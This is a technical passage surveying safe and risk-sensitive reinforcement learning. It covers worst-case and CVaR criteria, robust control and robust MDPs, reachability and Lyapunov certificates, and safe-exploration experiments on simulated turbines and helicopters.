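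In 2003 Gaskett tested this rule in a grid with a cliff and random slips, where the learner always took the action it rated highest. García and Fernández report that $\hat Q$-learning was extremely pessimistic, which could do more harm than good. The formula suggests that this happens because, if any move can slip towards the edge, enough bad luck can take the learner over the cliff from any square. The worst return then includes a fall whatever the learner does, and in that worst case its choices can only delay the fall.

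Gaskett's compromise went back to gradual averaging, with the target

$$r + \gamma\Bigl[(1-w)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + w \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr].$$

At $w = 0$ this is ordinary Q-learning. At $w = 0.5$ the learner was as pessimistic as Heger's, though it did sometimes reach the goal. The second term uses the worst next action, which the learner controls, rather than the worst random outcome, so the rule protects the learner more from its own future mistakes than from the slips.

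Heger also suggested disregarding returns below a threshold if their combined probability is less than a chosen level. This is close to value at risk in finance, which is the return at the boundary of a chosen worst fraction of cases. But this approach overcorrects for the pessimism of the worst-case criterion. At a level of 10 per cent, it ignores policy A's 5 per cent chance of losing 100 and rates A at 10.

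### Weighting bad surprises

Exponential utility was difficult to combine with Q-learning and similar algorithms, which move an estimate a small step towards each new sample. This works for estimating an average, but the certain equivalent is the logarithm of an average of exponentials. With a single sample, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving the sample itself, so moving towards each sample gives the ordinary average again. Borkar avoided this problem in 2002 with a variant of Q-learning for finite problems, and *A Learning Algorithm for Risk-Sensitive Cost* later extended the approach to approximate values and continuous states. García and Fernández still found much less work on exponential utility in reinforcement learning than in planning with known models.

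Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) left the return alone and changed the size of the learning step. If $v$ is the present estimate and $x$ is the new sample (the reward plus the discounted value of the next state), their rule is

$$v \leftarrow v + \alpha\,u\,(x - v), \qquad u = \begin{cases} 1-\kappa & \text{if } x \ge v,\\ 1+\kappa & \text{if } x < v.\end{cases}$$

With $\kappa$ above zero, bad surprises move the estimate further than good ones of the same size. At $\kappa = 0.5$ they count three times as much, and the estimate for policy A settles around −5, where the average upward adjustment, $0.5 \times 0.95 \times 15$, equals the average downward adjustment, $1.5 \times 0.05 \times 95$. Policy B becomes the better choice once $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.046. At $\kappa = 1$ good surprises have no effect and the estimate falls to the worst case.

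For a single step, this rule settles on a value that statisticians have called an expectile since 1987. Patel, Gupte and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective*, note that expectiles are the only coherent risk measures that are also elicitable. An elicitable measure minimizes an average error over samples, which makes it possible to learn in small steps. Coherent measures satisfy a list of axioms, including monotonicity, which rules out the variance penalty's mistake of rejecting a policy that is never worse than the alternative, and sub-additivity, which implies that diversification cannot increase risk.

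The rule also resembles human learning. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) generalizes the rule by applying a utility function to each surprise, and derives a form of Q-learning that converges. This algorithm fitted people's choices significantly better than the risk-neutral version, and its surprise signal correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in reward.

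AI safety researchers at DeepMind took up this work. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) cites Mihatsch and Neuneier and addresses the difficulty they identified. It replaces the abrupt change from $1-\kappa$ to $1+\kappa$ with a smooth curve. Delétang and colleagues proved that, for samples from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the new rule settles exactly at the exponential certain equivalent. Their test with uniformly distributed samples showed a bias. Policy A fits the assumption of normality even less well, because its return takes only two values. At $\eta = 0.01$, the rule settles at about 1.79 for Policy A, while the correct value is 0.45.

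### The probability of an error state

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, kept harm out of the return altogether. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode. The return is the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to include the cost of an explosion in it, especially if people might die. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$, their measure of risk is

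$$\rho^\pi(s) = P(\text{some } s_t \text{ is an error state} \mid s_0 = s),$$

and they looked for the policy with the highest value $V^\pi$ whose risk stays below a limit $\omega$. A cost of 1 on entering an error state, with no discounting and the run ending there, has $\rho^\pi$ as its expected total. The problem is therefore a CMDP.

Their algorithm maximizes $\xi V^\pi - \rho^\pi$. It starts with $\xi = 0$, which minimizes risk and shows whether the limit $\omega$ is achievable, and then raises $\xi$ in steps until the risk exceeds $\omega$. The reciprocal of $\xi$ acts as a Lagrange multiplier. In the earlier small grid problem, the lowest-risk policy had an average value of 0.442 and kept the risk below 13 per cent from every starting square. The highest-value policy reached 0.46 but exceeded 13 per cent risk from two squares. The algorithm considers only deterministic policies, so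 it can miss the constrained optimum, as the theory of CMDPs predicts.

A larger test used a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller had to keep the outflow near 0.8 for 16 steps while random inflows pushed the tank's level towards its limits. With a required 90 per cent chance of staying within the limits, the learned controller's total squared deviation from the target was 0.02, compared with 0.0484 for an earlier analytical method. Much of the improvement came from letting the controller observe the level. The earlier method fixed its schedule in advance, and a learned schedule that was also fixed in advance had a deviation of 0.0622, worse than the analytical method's.

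Geibel and Wysotzki also ran the Mihatsch–Neuneier rule on the tank and found that changing $\kappa$ made no real difference. The reward depended only on the outflow, so holding the outflow at 0.8 gave the best possible return with no variance, even when the tank overflowed. The error-state measure counts the overflow but does not reflect how bad an error is, since a loss of 100 and a loss of a million count the same if they are equally likely.

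### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes account of both the probability and the size of bad outcomes. For the worst fraction $q$ of cases, and a continuous return,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(R) = E[R \mid R \le \nu_q],$$

where $\nu_q$ is the value at risk. The worst tenth of policy A's runs consists half of losses of 100 and half of returns of 10, so its CVaR is −45.

Financial models often assume that an investor's choices leave asset prices alone. A robot's policy, by contrast, affects which outcomes occur, and earlier CVaR methods could not handle this on large problems. García and Fernández mention a method from 2010 that had proved effective only on a problem with 14 states. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a formula for how CVaR changes with the parameters $\theta$ of a policy:

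$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q = E\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr)(R - \nu_q)\;\Big|\;R \le \nu_q\Bigr].$$

To use it, the program simulates $N$ runs, sorts them by return and keeps the worst $qN$. It uses the highest return among the kept runs as its estimate of $\nu_q$. It then makes the actions in those runs less likely, in proportion to how far each run's return fell below $\nu_q$. Ordinary policy gradient methods may subtract any constant from the return, but this method must subtract $\nu_q$. Tamar and colleagues gave an example in which leaving it out makes the error arbitrarily large.

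They tested the method on Tetris, changing the scores so that clearing four lines at once earned 16 points and a single line earned 1. The CVaR policy had a lower average score than the standard policy but did better in its worst twentieth of games. It was less likely to build deep wells, the narrow gaps that score well when filled but raise the stack until then. The algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum. The same is true of the methods in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014), which optimize a combination of the average and CVaR, and in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (Prashanth, 2014), which use CVaR as a constraint.

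The criteria differ more clearly on a third policy, C, which returns 10 with probability 0.995 and loses 1,000 otherwise. Its loss is ten times as large as A's and a tenth as likely.

| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 4.5 | 4 | 4.95 |
| Exponential utility, $\eta = 0.001$ | 4.20 | 4 | 1.31 |
| Exponential utility, $\eta = 0.01$ | 0.45 | 4 | −471 |
| Average minus 0.01 times variance | −1.2 | 4 | −45.8 |
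| Worst case | −100 | 4 | −1,000 |
| Weighted surprises, $\kappa = 0.5$ | −5 | 4 | −5 |
| Value at risk, worst tenth | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | −45 | 4 | −40.5 |
| Probability of the loss | 5% | 0 | 0.5% |

CVaR rates C slightly above A because it averages the outcomes in the tail, and making a loss ten times larger but ten times rarer barely changes that average. This ranking is poor if a loss of 1,000 means bankruptcy and a loss of 100 does not. Exponential utility rates C far below A, but at $\eta = 0.01$ nearly all of C's rating comes from an event that happens once in 200 runs, so a small error in that probability changes the rating a great deal.

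### Plans that change halfway

Suppose nine runs in ten end with a sure return of 50, and the tenth reaches a choice between A and B. An owner judges plans by their CVaR, the average return over the worst tenth of runs. Those are the runs that reach the choice, so the owner compares the average returns of A and B, 4.5 and 4, and plans to take A. When a run does reach the choice, applying the same criterion from that point gives −45 for A and 4 for B, so the owner switches to B. The criterion is time-inconsistent because the plan that was best at the start is no longer best later, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

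Exponential utility avoids the problem only when returns are not discounted. With a discount factor of 0.95, a return that starts $t$ steps from now shrinks by $0.95^t$, which has the same effect on choices as shrinking $\eta$. An owner with $\eta = 0.01$ prefers B today but plans to take A if the choice comes up 36 steps from now. *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* shows that optimal policies under exponential utility need not be stationary.

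Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel argue in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming* that relying on Bellman's principle of optimality determines how risk can enter the problem. A nested risk measure, which applies the risk criterion at each step to the value of the next, is one way to satisfy the principle. In the example, the nested measure assigns the choice a value of 4 from the start, so the plan is B throughout. The Mihatsch–Neuneier rule is nested in this sense.

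However, nesting makes caution accumulate. For two independent steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 and otherwise no effect, the CVaR of the total over its worst tenth is −110. The nested version gives −200, as if both losses were certain, although the chance of both is only one in a hundred. Patel and colleagues also point out that step-by-step expectile methods do not necessarily optimize the expectile of the total.

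The alternative is to keep the original plan and give the policy enough memory to follow it. CVaR has the equivalent form

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(R) = \max_b\Bigl\{\,b - \tfrac{1}{q}E\bigl[\max(b - R,\,0)\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

and for a fixed $b$ this is the expected value of a function of the total return. A policy that knows the running total can optimize it by dynamic programming. Tamar and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Bäuerle and Ott that some function of the accumulated reward is enough memory under certain conditions, though their own Tetris policy did without it and still played sensibly. Which answer is better depends on who bears the loss. The owner of a large fleet may want the plan that is best over all runs. A person standing next to the robot when it reaches the choice would probably prefer B.

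### Too few bad runs

A learner that optimizes the tail discards most of its data. In the Tetris experiment, each estimate used 1,000 games, but only the worst 50 affected the direction of learning. If a disaster happens once in 10,000 runs, about 90 per cent of batches of 1,000 runs will contain no example of it, and the CVaR estimated from those batches will not reflect the risk.

Importance sampling is the standard remedy. The simulator produces bad events more often than they really occur, and the program gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. If a one-in-10,000 disaster occurs in half of the simulated runs, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/5,000. With $q = 0.01$ and batches of 200 games, which leave two games in the tail, Tamar and colleagues found that importance sampling more than doubled the speed of convergence. The method needs a simulator whose probabilities the designer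 can change and some idea of where the disasters lie. A robot learning in a real building has neither unless someone has already modelled the building's hazards, such as a staircase.

### Risk-sensitive learning in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has mostly improved the older criteria rather than replacing them. Patel and colleagues developed a policy gradient method for the expectile of the total return, with error bounds for finite samples. In simulated robot tasks, it achieved higher average reward and lower variance than an ordinary policy gradient and than methods based on CVaR or variance. They also proved that the error in estimating an expectile cannot in general shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ observed steps, so halving the error takes about four times the data.

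Keeping a running total has also become more practical as a remedy. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) recall in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that policies that depend only on the current state can, in general, optimize the expected utility of the return only when the utility is linear or exponential. Work from 2025 had extended this to a broader class of utilities by adding a running total to the state. Moghimi and Ávila Pires used the same method for constraints and penalized only the cost above a budget. In a simulated driving task, a version that limited the average cost kept that average just under the budget, but individual runs often exceeded the budget, sometimes by more than a factor of two. Penalizing the excess reduced its average to nearly zero, with a relatively small loss of reward.

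Researchers have returned to exponential utility as a way to keep a system within a set of safe states. Under a fixed policy, the probability that the system is still in the safe set after $n$ steps shrinks roughly like $\Lambda^n$ for some $\Lambda$ of at most 1. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) shows that maximizing $\log \Lambda$ is an exponential-utility problem in which the reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of staying safe. Its Q-learning algorithm solves this problem without knowing the transition probabilities, while a slower process minimizes the ordinary running cost. Unless some policy achieves $\Lambda = 1$, the method can only postpone failure. At $\Lambda = 0.999$, about half of all runs have left the safe set after 693 steps.

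## Theory of an uncertain model: robust control and robust decision processes

Risk-sensitive criteria still depend on the designer having the right probabilities. If the robot skids once in twenty trips but the model puts the rate at once in a hundred, the CVaR calculated from the model will be wrong, and so will the average. Control engineers and operations researchers treated this as a separate problem. They assumed only that the true system lies near the model, and looked for controllers that work for every system in that neighbourhood.

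### No guaranteed margin

By the 1970s control engineers had a standard method for controlling a machine with noisy sensors, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. It assumes linear equations of motion, a cost that is quadratic in the errors and the control effort, and Gaussian noise. A Kalman filter combines the model's predictions with the measurements to estimate the machine's state, and a regulator applies a correction proportional to that estimate. If the model is correct, no other controller has a lower average cost.

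A regulator that measures the full state directly, with no filter, also tolerates a good deal of model error. Theorists had proved that it stays stable even if the actuator delivers only half the force that the model predicts. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) settled the open question of whether LQG controllers had any such guaranteed margin by showing that they have none.

The proof is a single example with two state variables, one control and one measurement. Let $m$ be the actuator's real strength divided by the strength in the model, so that $m = 1$ means a perfect model. The controlled system can be stable only if

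$$1 + (1-m)\,df > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)\,df > 0.$$

Here $f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$, where $q$ is the weight the designer puts on errors, and $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the intensity of the noise driving the system. If $q$ and $\sigma$ are both 60, then $f = d = 10$ and $m$ must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. An actuator just over 1 per cent stronger than expected makes the machine unstable. Raising $q$ and $\sigma$ shrinks the range towards zero.

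Doyle added that engineers had often lowered the weight on control effort, or raised the assumed noise, because they believed this made a design less sensitive. In the example, both changes make the margins worse.

The result mattered because engineers had hoped that an optimal controller would also be robust, as the regulator without a filter is. Doyle advised testing the margins of every LQG design separately. In the following decade, theorists made the model error part of the design problem.

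### A game against the disturbance

H-infinity control, which George Zames proposed around 1981, drops the assumption that disturbances are random. The designer instead bounds how much any disturbance can be amplified. Suppose a robot should keep to the middle of a corridor. Its distance from the middle line follows

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the steering correction and $w_t$ is a push from an uneven floor. The robot starts on the line, and the designer wants

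$$\sum_t (x_t^2 + u_t^2) \;\le\; g^2 \sum_t w_t^2$$

for every sequence of pushes with finite total energy, with $g$ as small as possible. This is equivalent to a game in which the controller picks $u$ to minimize, and an opponent picks $w$ to maximize, the left side minus the right. The opponent pays $g^2$ for each unit of energy, so it gains nothing from large pushes unless the robot amplifies them. The game has its own version of Bellman's equation,

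$$V(x) = \min_u \max_w \bigl\{x^2 + u^2 - g^2 w^2 + V(x+u+w)\bigr\}.$$

Substituting $V(x) = p\,x^2$ turns this into an equation for $p$, which has a valid solution for every $g^2$ above 2 and for none below. As $g^2$ approaches 2, the best steering rule approaches $u = -x$, a full correction at every step. The ordinary optimal controller, designed for random pushes of variance 1, corrects less.

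| Steering rule | Average cost per step, random pushes | Energy amplification, worst pushes | Model error tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u = -0.618x$ (ordinary optimum) | 1.62 | 3.62 | 0.53 |
| $u = -x$ (H-infinity limit) | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |

The worst disturbance in both cases is a steady push in one direction. Under the ordinary rule, a steady push of 1 holds the robot 1.618 off the line while it steers back by 1 at every step, so the squared distance and squared steering add up to $1.618^2 + 1^2 \approx 3.62$ per step.

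The last column shows why a method for handling disturbances also handles model errors. A model error acts like a disturbance whose size depends on the system's own motion. According to the small-gain theorem, the loop stays stable if the error's amplification times the loop's amplification is below 1. The H-infinity rule amplifies a disturbance's amplitude by at most $\sqrt 2$, so it tolerates errors of up to $1/\sqrt 2$, or 0.71, of the combined size of $x$ and $u$. In exchange, its average cost is about a quarter higher when the disturbances really are random.

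*The driver and the engineer*, a 2020 conference paper, compares reinforcement learning to a racing driver and robust control to the engineer who designs the car. It argues that robust control may have had more influence through the hard limits it establishes on what any controller can achieve than through the controllers themselves. In the corridor, one such limit is that no steering rule can bring the amplification below 2.

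### The robust Bellman equation

Operations researchers arrived at a similar game by studying estimation error. The designer of an MDP usually estimates its transition probabilities from a limited record of past transitions, and small errors in these estimates can change which policy is best. A robust MDP replaces each estimated distribution with a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of plausible ones, and its solution is the policy with the highest return under the worst of them. The idea dates to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, later worked out the modern theory at about the same time. Journal versions of both papers appeared in 2005.

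Consider a policy that runs for two steps, with rewards $r_0$ and $r_1$. An adversary chooses the distribution $p_0$ for the first step and $p_1$ for the second. If every $p_1$ remains available whatever $p_0$ was, then

$$\min_{p_0,\,p_1} E_{p_0}\bigl[r_0 + E_{p_1}[r_1]\bigr] = \min_{p_0} E_{p_0}\Bigl[r_0 + \min_{p_1} E_{p_1}[r_1]\Bigr].$$

The inner minimum is simply the worst-case value of the state where the first step ends. Repeating the argument backwards from the last step, and letting the robot pick the best action at each one, gives the robust Bellman equation, here in its discounted form:

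$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

Like the ordinary Bellman equation, the robust one has exactly one solution. If two guesses at $V$ differ by at most $\delta$ in every state, one update leaves them at most $\gamma\delta$ apart, so repeated updates from any starting guess converge to the same answer. Iyengar proved that the best policy can be deterministic and ignore the past. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that the value is the same even if the adversary has to commit first.

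Suppose an action in a single-step decision succeeds with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95. Success gives a reward of 10, failure gives a reward of −30, and a safe alternative always gives a reward of 5.

| Assumed chance of success | Value of the risky action | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8 | risky |
| 0.90 (estimate) | 6 | risky |
| 0.85 (worst case) | 4 | safe |

At the estimated probability of 0.9, the risky action is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 30 = 6$, which beats the safe action's 5. The adversary chooses 0.85, which lowers the value to 4, so the robust policy takes the safe action. This is much milder than Heger's worst-case criterion, under which the risky action would be worth −30, because the robust adversary chooses only the probability and the outcome is still random.

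The choice also depends on how much data the designer has. About 140 attempts, nine in ten of them successful, give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.95. After about 550 attempts with the same success rate, the lower end reaches 0.875, where the two actions tie, and with more data the robust policy chooses the risky action. If the true chance is 0.9, the cautious action scores an average of one point less per decision until then.

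When there are many possible next states, the designer needs a set of whole distributions. Both groups used the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Iyengar's set contains every $p$ with $D(p \,\|\, \hat p) \le t$, where $\hat p$ is the distribution of next states in the record. Statistical theory gives the $t$ for any desired confidence, and $t$ is inversely proportional to the number of observations. Nilim and El Ghaoui argued against putting a separate interval around each probability, because these intervals represent statistical error poorly and can make the policy very conservative.

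The inner minimum then reduces to a search over one number, and Nilim and El Ghaoui concluded that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost". In Iyengar's tests on random problems, however, robust value iteration took nearly twice as long as ordinary value iteration with 500 states, and almost five times as long with 2,000.

Iyengar also compared robust and ordinary policies on random stopping problems, in which a decision-maker chooses at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or pay to continue. At 95 per cent confidence, the robust policy gave up about 15 per cent of the value under the estimated probabilities, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. The two policies apparently differed in only a few states. However, both figures come from the estimated model and the set of models around it. Iyengar generated the data from a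 known system but did not report how either policy performed on that system.

### An adversary that chooses separately

The derivation depended on the assumption that the adversary's choice at one point never limits its choices elsewhere, a property called rectangularity. Iyengar pointed out that Nilim and El Ghaoui had used the recursion without discussing this condition, although the recursion holds only for uncertainty sets that satisfy it.

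Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves this with a map of towns joined by one-way roads. The traveller has no choices and earns a point on every visit to the starting town. The adversary sets the probabilities of taking each road, subject to a condition that links them all: for each town, the probabilities of arriving there from all the towns must sum to 1. The adversary minimizes the return by delaying each visit to the start as long as possible, and the longest possible delay is a tour that visits every other town exactly once. Deciding whether a map has such a tour is NP-hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the Bellman update, because the contracting update that guarantees a solution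 does not exist for non-rectangular sets.

Rectangularity makes the problem solvable by letting the adversary combine worst cases that could not occur together in the real world. Iyengar shows this with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or green in an unknown mix, with the number of blue balls known to lie between 15 and 45. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and then reveals its colour. A bet that pays 90 points if the ball is red is worth 30 points whatever the mix, because a third of the balls are red. The robust recursion gives it a value of 18. At the first announcement, the adversary assumes 15 blue balls, so the chance that the ball is not green is 45 in 90. At the second, it assumes 45 blue balls, which contradicts the first assumption but lowers the chance that a ball known not to be green is red to 30 in 75.

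Another example, adapted from Grand-Clément, shows what happens when the adversary can also change its choice over time. A robot enters a room with two doors. One leads to a charger, worth 1 point, and the other to an empty closet. The robot goes back to the room from either one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best return the robot can guarantee depends on what the adversary may do.

| The adversary may | Best policy | Guaranteed return |
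|---|---|---|
| fix one of the two layouts for the whole run | pick a door at random, then remember | 4.29 |
| swap the layout before every visit | pick a door at random every time | 2.37 |
| choose separately what is behind each door | any | 0 |

In the last row, the adversary puts a closet behind both doors, although the designer knows that one of them leads to the charger. Iyengar used this kind of rectangularity, with a separate choice for every state and action, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) extended the theory to the middle row, using sets that let the adversary choose separately in each state but can link the actions available there. A Bellman equation still solves the problem if the sets are convex, but the best policy may have to randomize. In Grand-Clément's example with two states and two actions, it takes the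 first action with probability $\sqrt 3 - 1$, about 0.73.

Whether this extra power is unrealistic depends on the application. Iyengar compared two networks with uncertain delays. In a road network, a driver may not return to the same junction for hours, and by then the traffic has changed, so it is reasonable to let the adversary choose again. In a data network, packets pass through the same node many times before conditions change, so a new choice at each visit is too pessimistic. The delivery robot's case is closer to the data network. If the floor is wet, it is probably wet in the whole corridor for the whole morning, so the robot can learn from one skid that it is more likely to skid again, but the rectangular model cannot represent this.

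### Certified safe regions

A robust MDP protects the average return, so its policy may still send the robot down the stairs now and then. Reachability analysis asks from which states the robot can stay off the stairs for certain. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance from state $s$ to the nearest unsafe state, negative if $s$ is itself unsafe, and let $f(s,a,w)$ be the next state after action $a$ and disturbance $w$. Starting from $V_0 = \ell$, the computation repeats

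$$V_{k+1}(s) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(s),\ \max_a \min_w V_k\bigl(f(s,a,w)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

$V_k(s)$ is the closest the robot comes to the unsafe set within $k$ steps if it acts as well as possible against the worst disturbances. The equation uses the same maximum and minimum operations as the robust Bellman equation, but it keeps the lowest value along the way instead of adding up rewards. Once the values stop changing, the states where $V$ is above zero form the certified region.

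Suppose a robot is rolling straight towards a staircase, and its brakes slow it by between 1 and 2 metres per second squared, depending on the floor. To be sure of stopping in time, it must start braking while its distance from the staircase is still above $v^2/2$, where $v$ is its speed. At 2 metres per second, that distance is 2 metres. Farther away, it can take any action, including exploring at random. Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry (1999) called such a controller least restrictive because it overrides other goals only at the boundary of the safe region. They developed the method for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches, such as changes in an aircraft's flight mode.

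Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) gave a continuous-time version and computed it for an aircraft that must avoid another, whatever the other does. They solved a partial differential equation on a grid over the possible states. The method's main weakness is the size of this grid. With 100 points per variable, it needs a million points for the three variables that describe the relative position and heading of two aircraft. A quadrotor has 12 variables, for its position, orientation and their rates of change, so the grid would need $10^{24}$ points.

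Lyapunov functions can show that a system is safe without using a grid. A Lyapunov function $V$ assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system moves. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) gives the example of an oven that should settle at 200 °F and must stay below 400. If $V$ is the distance from 200, a suitable heater setting makes $V$ shrink steadily. An oven that starts at 350 has $V = 150$, so it stays between 50 and 350. Every starting temperature with $V$ below 200 is therefore safe. El Mabsout's general condition requires only that some action keeps $V$ from rising, which is enough to stay in the region. Reaching the target requires a stronger condition, such as a minimum fall in $V$ at each step.

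Perkins and Barto (2002) applied Lyapunov functions to reinforcement learning. They gave the learner a set of controllers instead of raw actions, and designed each controller to lower the Lyapunov function $V$ by at least some amount $\Delta$ per step until the system reaches the goal. The learner may switch among them in any order. If $V$ starts at 150 and $\Delta$ is 5, the system reaches the goal within 30 steps, even if every choice is random. The guarantee therefore holds from the first training run and for practically any learning algorithm, unlike the convergence theorems for constrained MDPs. Researchers later used both Lyapunov functions and reachability analysis on flying robots.

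Finding $V$ is the hard part. For a linear system with 12 variables, solving a standard matrix equation gives a quadratic $V$ with 78 coefficients. There is no general method for nonlinear systems, and Perkins and Barto relied on an engineer's knowledge of each task. A poorly chosen $V$ is still valid but may certify only a small part of the region that is actually safe.

### When the uncertainty set is wrong

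All these guarantees assume that the set of models contains the true system. If it does, the policy's return on the true system cannot be lower than its worst return in the set. Grand-Clément notes that the guarantee therefore holds at least as often as the set contains the true system, and Wiesemann and colleagues built their method on the same argument. For example, if the set contains the true probabilities with 95 per cent confidence, the policy achieves its promised return with at least 95 per cent confidence.

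However, the 95 per cent confidence has to apply to the whole model at once. In a model with 1,000 pairs of state and action, about 50 of the separate 95 per cent intervals would miss the true value. A standard way to cover all the pairs together is to raise each interval to 99.995 per cent confidence, which roughly doubles its width. In the one-step example with 140 attempts, this lowers the robust value of the risky action from 4 to about 1.9. A designer who finds such policies too cautious will be tempted to use smaller uncertainty sets, but the guarantee then loses its statistical basis.

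The harm from a wrong uncertainty set depends on the method and on how far the truth lies outside the set. If an oven's heater is somewhat stronger than the model assumes, the temperature may settle at 230 °F instead of 200. The Lyapunov argument is then false as stated, but the temperature is still far below the limit of 400. Reachability analysis leaves no such margin, because it lets the robot go right up to the boundary. If the brakes manage only 0.8 metres per second squared instead of the assumed minimum of 1, a robot that starts braking 2 metres from the stairs is still moving at 0.9 metres per second when it reaches them.

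Small errors also accumulate over long runs. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step with a discount factor of 0.99, and no model in the set includes a fall. The guaranteed return is 100. If each step in fact carries a 1 per cent chance of a fall that ends the run, the average return is about 50. Widening the intervals around the transitions already in the model cannot fix this, because the fall is not among them.

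Even an uncertainty set that contains the true system does not protect against a wrong requirement, the problem Russell and colleagues described. If the designer leaves the staircase off the list of unsafe states, a reachability computation will certify a route down it as safe.

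## Experiments on safe exploration in simulators and on robots

Reachability analysis uses the designer's model to certify a safe region before learning starts. A robot that stays inside this region cannot find out whether the area beyond it is also safe, and a designer without a good model has no region to start from. Between 2008 and 2016, several groups tested ways to let a learner explore gradually without serious damage. Most tests used simulators, and a few used flying robots.

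### A backup policy for a gas turbine

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) describes work at Siemens on controlling gas turbines. Operators want as much power as possible, but at high power the combustion chamber starts to hum, and strong humming damages the turbine. The paper's simulator has two variables, the fuel setting $f$ and the humming $h$. At each step the controller can raise the fuel by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or leave it unchanged. The humming then becomes $2f$ times its previous value (with a small minimum), so it grows when fuel is above 0.5 and shrinks when fuel is below 0.5. The reward rises with fuel and falls with humming, and any step with a reward below −1 counts as fatal.

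In this simulator, the reward can be high even when the controller can no longer avoid a fatal step. At a fuel setting of 0.9 and a humming level of 1, the reward is about 3.2. But even if the controller then cuts the fuel at every step, the humming reaches 8.9 on the sixth step and the reward drops to −1.65. Hans and colleagues called such a state supercritical, because no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal step from there. A state is critical if the controller can still avoid a fatal step but at least one action leads to a fatal step or a supercritical state.

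Their method needs two components. A backup policy takes the system from a critical state back to a safe one. A safety function estimates the lowest reward that will occur if the learner tries an action and then hands control to the backup policy. Many plants already have a cautious controller that can serve as the backup. Otherwise the designer can learn one from recorded data with the equation

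$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\Bigl\{ r(s,a,s'),\ \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a') \Bigr\},$$

which has the same form as the reachability recursion, with the reward in place of the distance to the unsafe set. The learner then works outwards from its starting state, trying every action that the safety function rates as safe at one level before it moves to the next.

Neither experiment produced a fatal step. In the first, the backup policy was a simple rule that raised the fuel at settings up to 0.4 and lowered it otherwise. Two standard algorithms then computed policies from the collected data. These policies earned average rewards of 1.164 and 1.166, against an optimum of 1.166. The second experiment used a backup policy learned from only 324 recorded steps. This policy was less safe than it could have been, so the safety function rejected some harmless actions and the learner explored a smaller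 area. Even so, one of the two algorithms again found the optimal policy.

The simulator has no randomness and only two variables. Hans and colleagues left open how to handle random systems with many variables and how to account for errors in the safety function. Siemens holds a patent on the approach, *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system* (Hans, Schafer and colleagues, 2013). Backup policies are still in use. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines several to define a safe region and trains another by reinforcement learning to enlarge that region.

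### Helicopters and human pilots

Abbeel, Coates and Ng taught a model helicopter flips, rolls and other aerobatics without random exploration, in work they summarized in 2010. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) describes the procedure. A human pilot demonstrates the manoeuvre, a program fits a model of the helicopter's dynamics to every flight recorded so far, and reinforcement learning finds a good policy for that model. The team then tries the policy on the real helicopter and can add the new flight to the data.

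Abbeel and Ng had earlier shown theoretically why this can work without deliberate exploration. If a policy performs worse than the model predicted, the flight supplies data about the situations where the model was wrong, and this can happen only a limited number of times. Their proof does not rule out a crash during one of these flights. García and Fernández also objected that the learner's performance depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations.

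The 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition included a simulated helicopter that had to hover in changing wind. The task had twelve state variables and four controls, and an episode lasted 6,000 steps unless the helicopter crashed, for instance by drifting more than 20 metres from its target. The contest penalized crashes only through the total score, by giving each one a large negative reward. Martín and de Lope won with an evolutionary method that started from neural networks imitating controllers known to be safe and allowed only small changes from one generation to the next.

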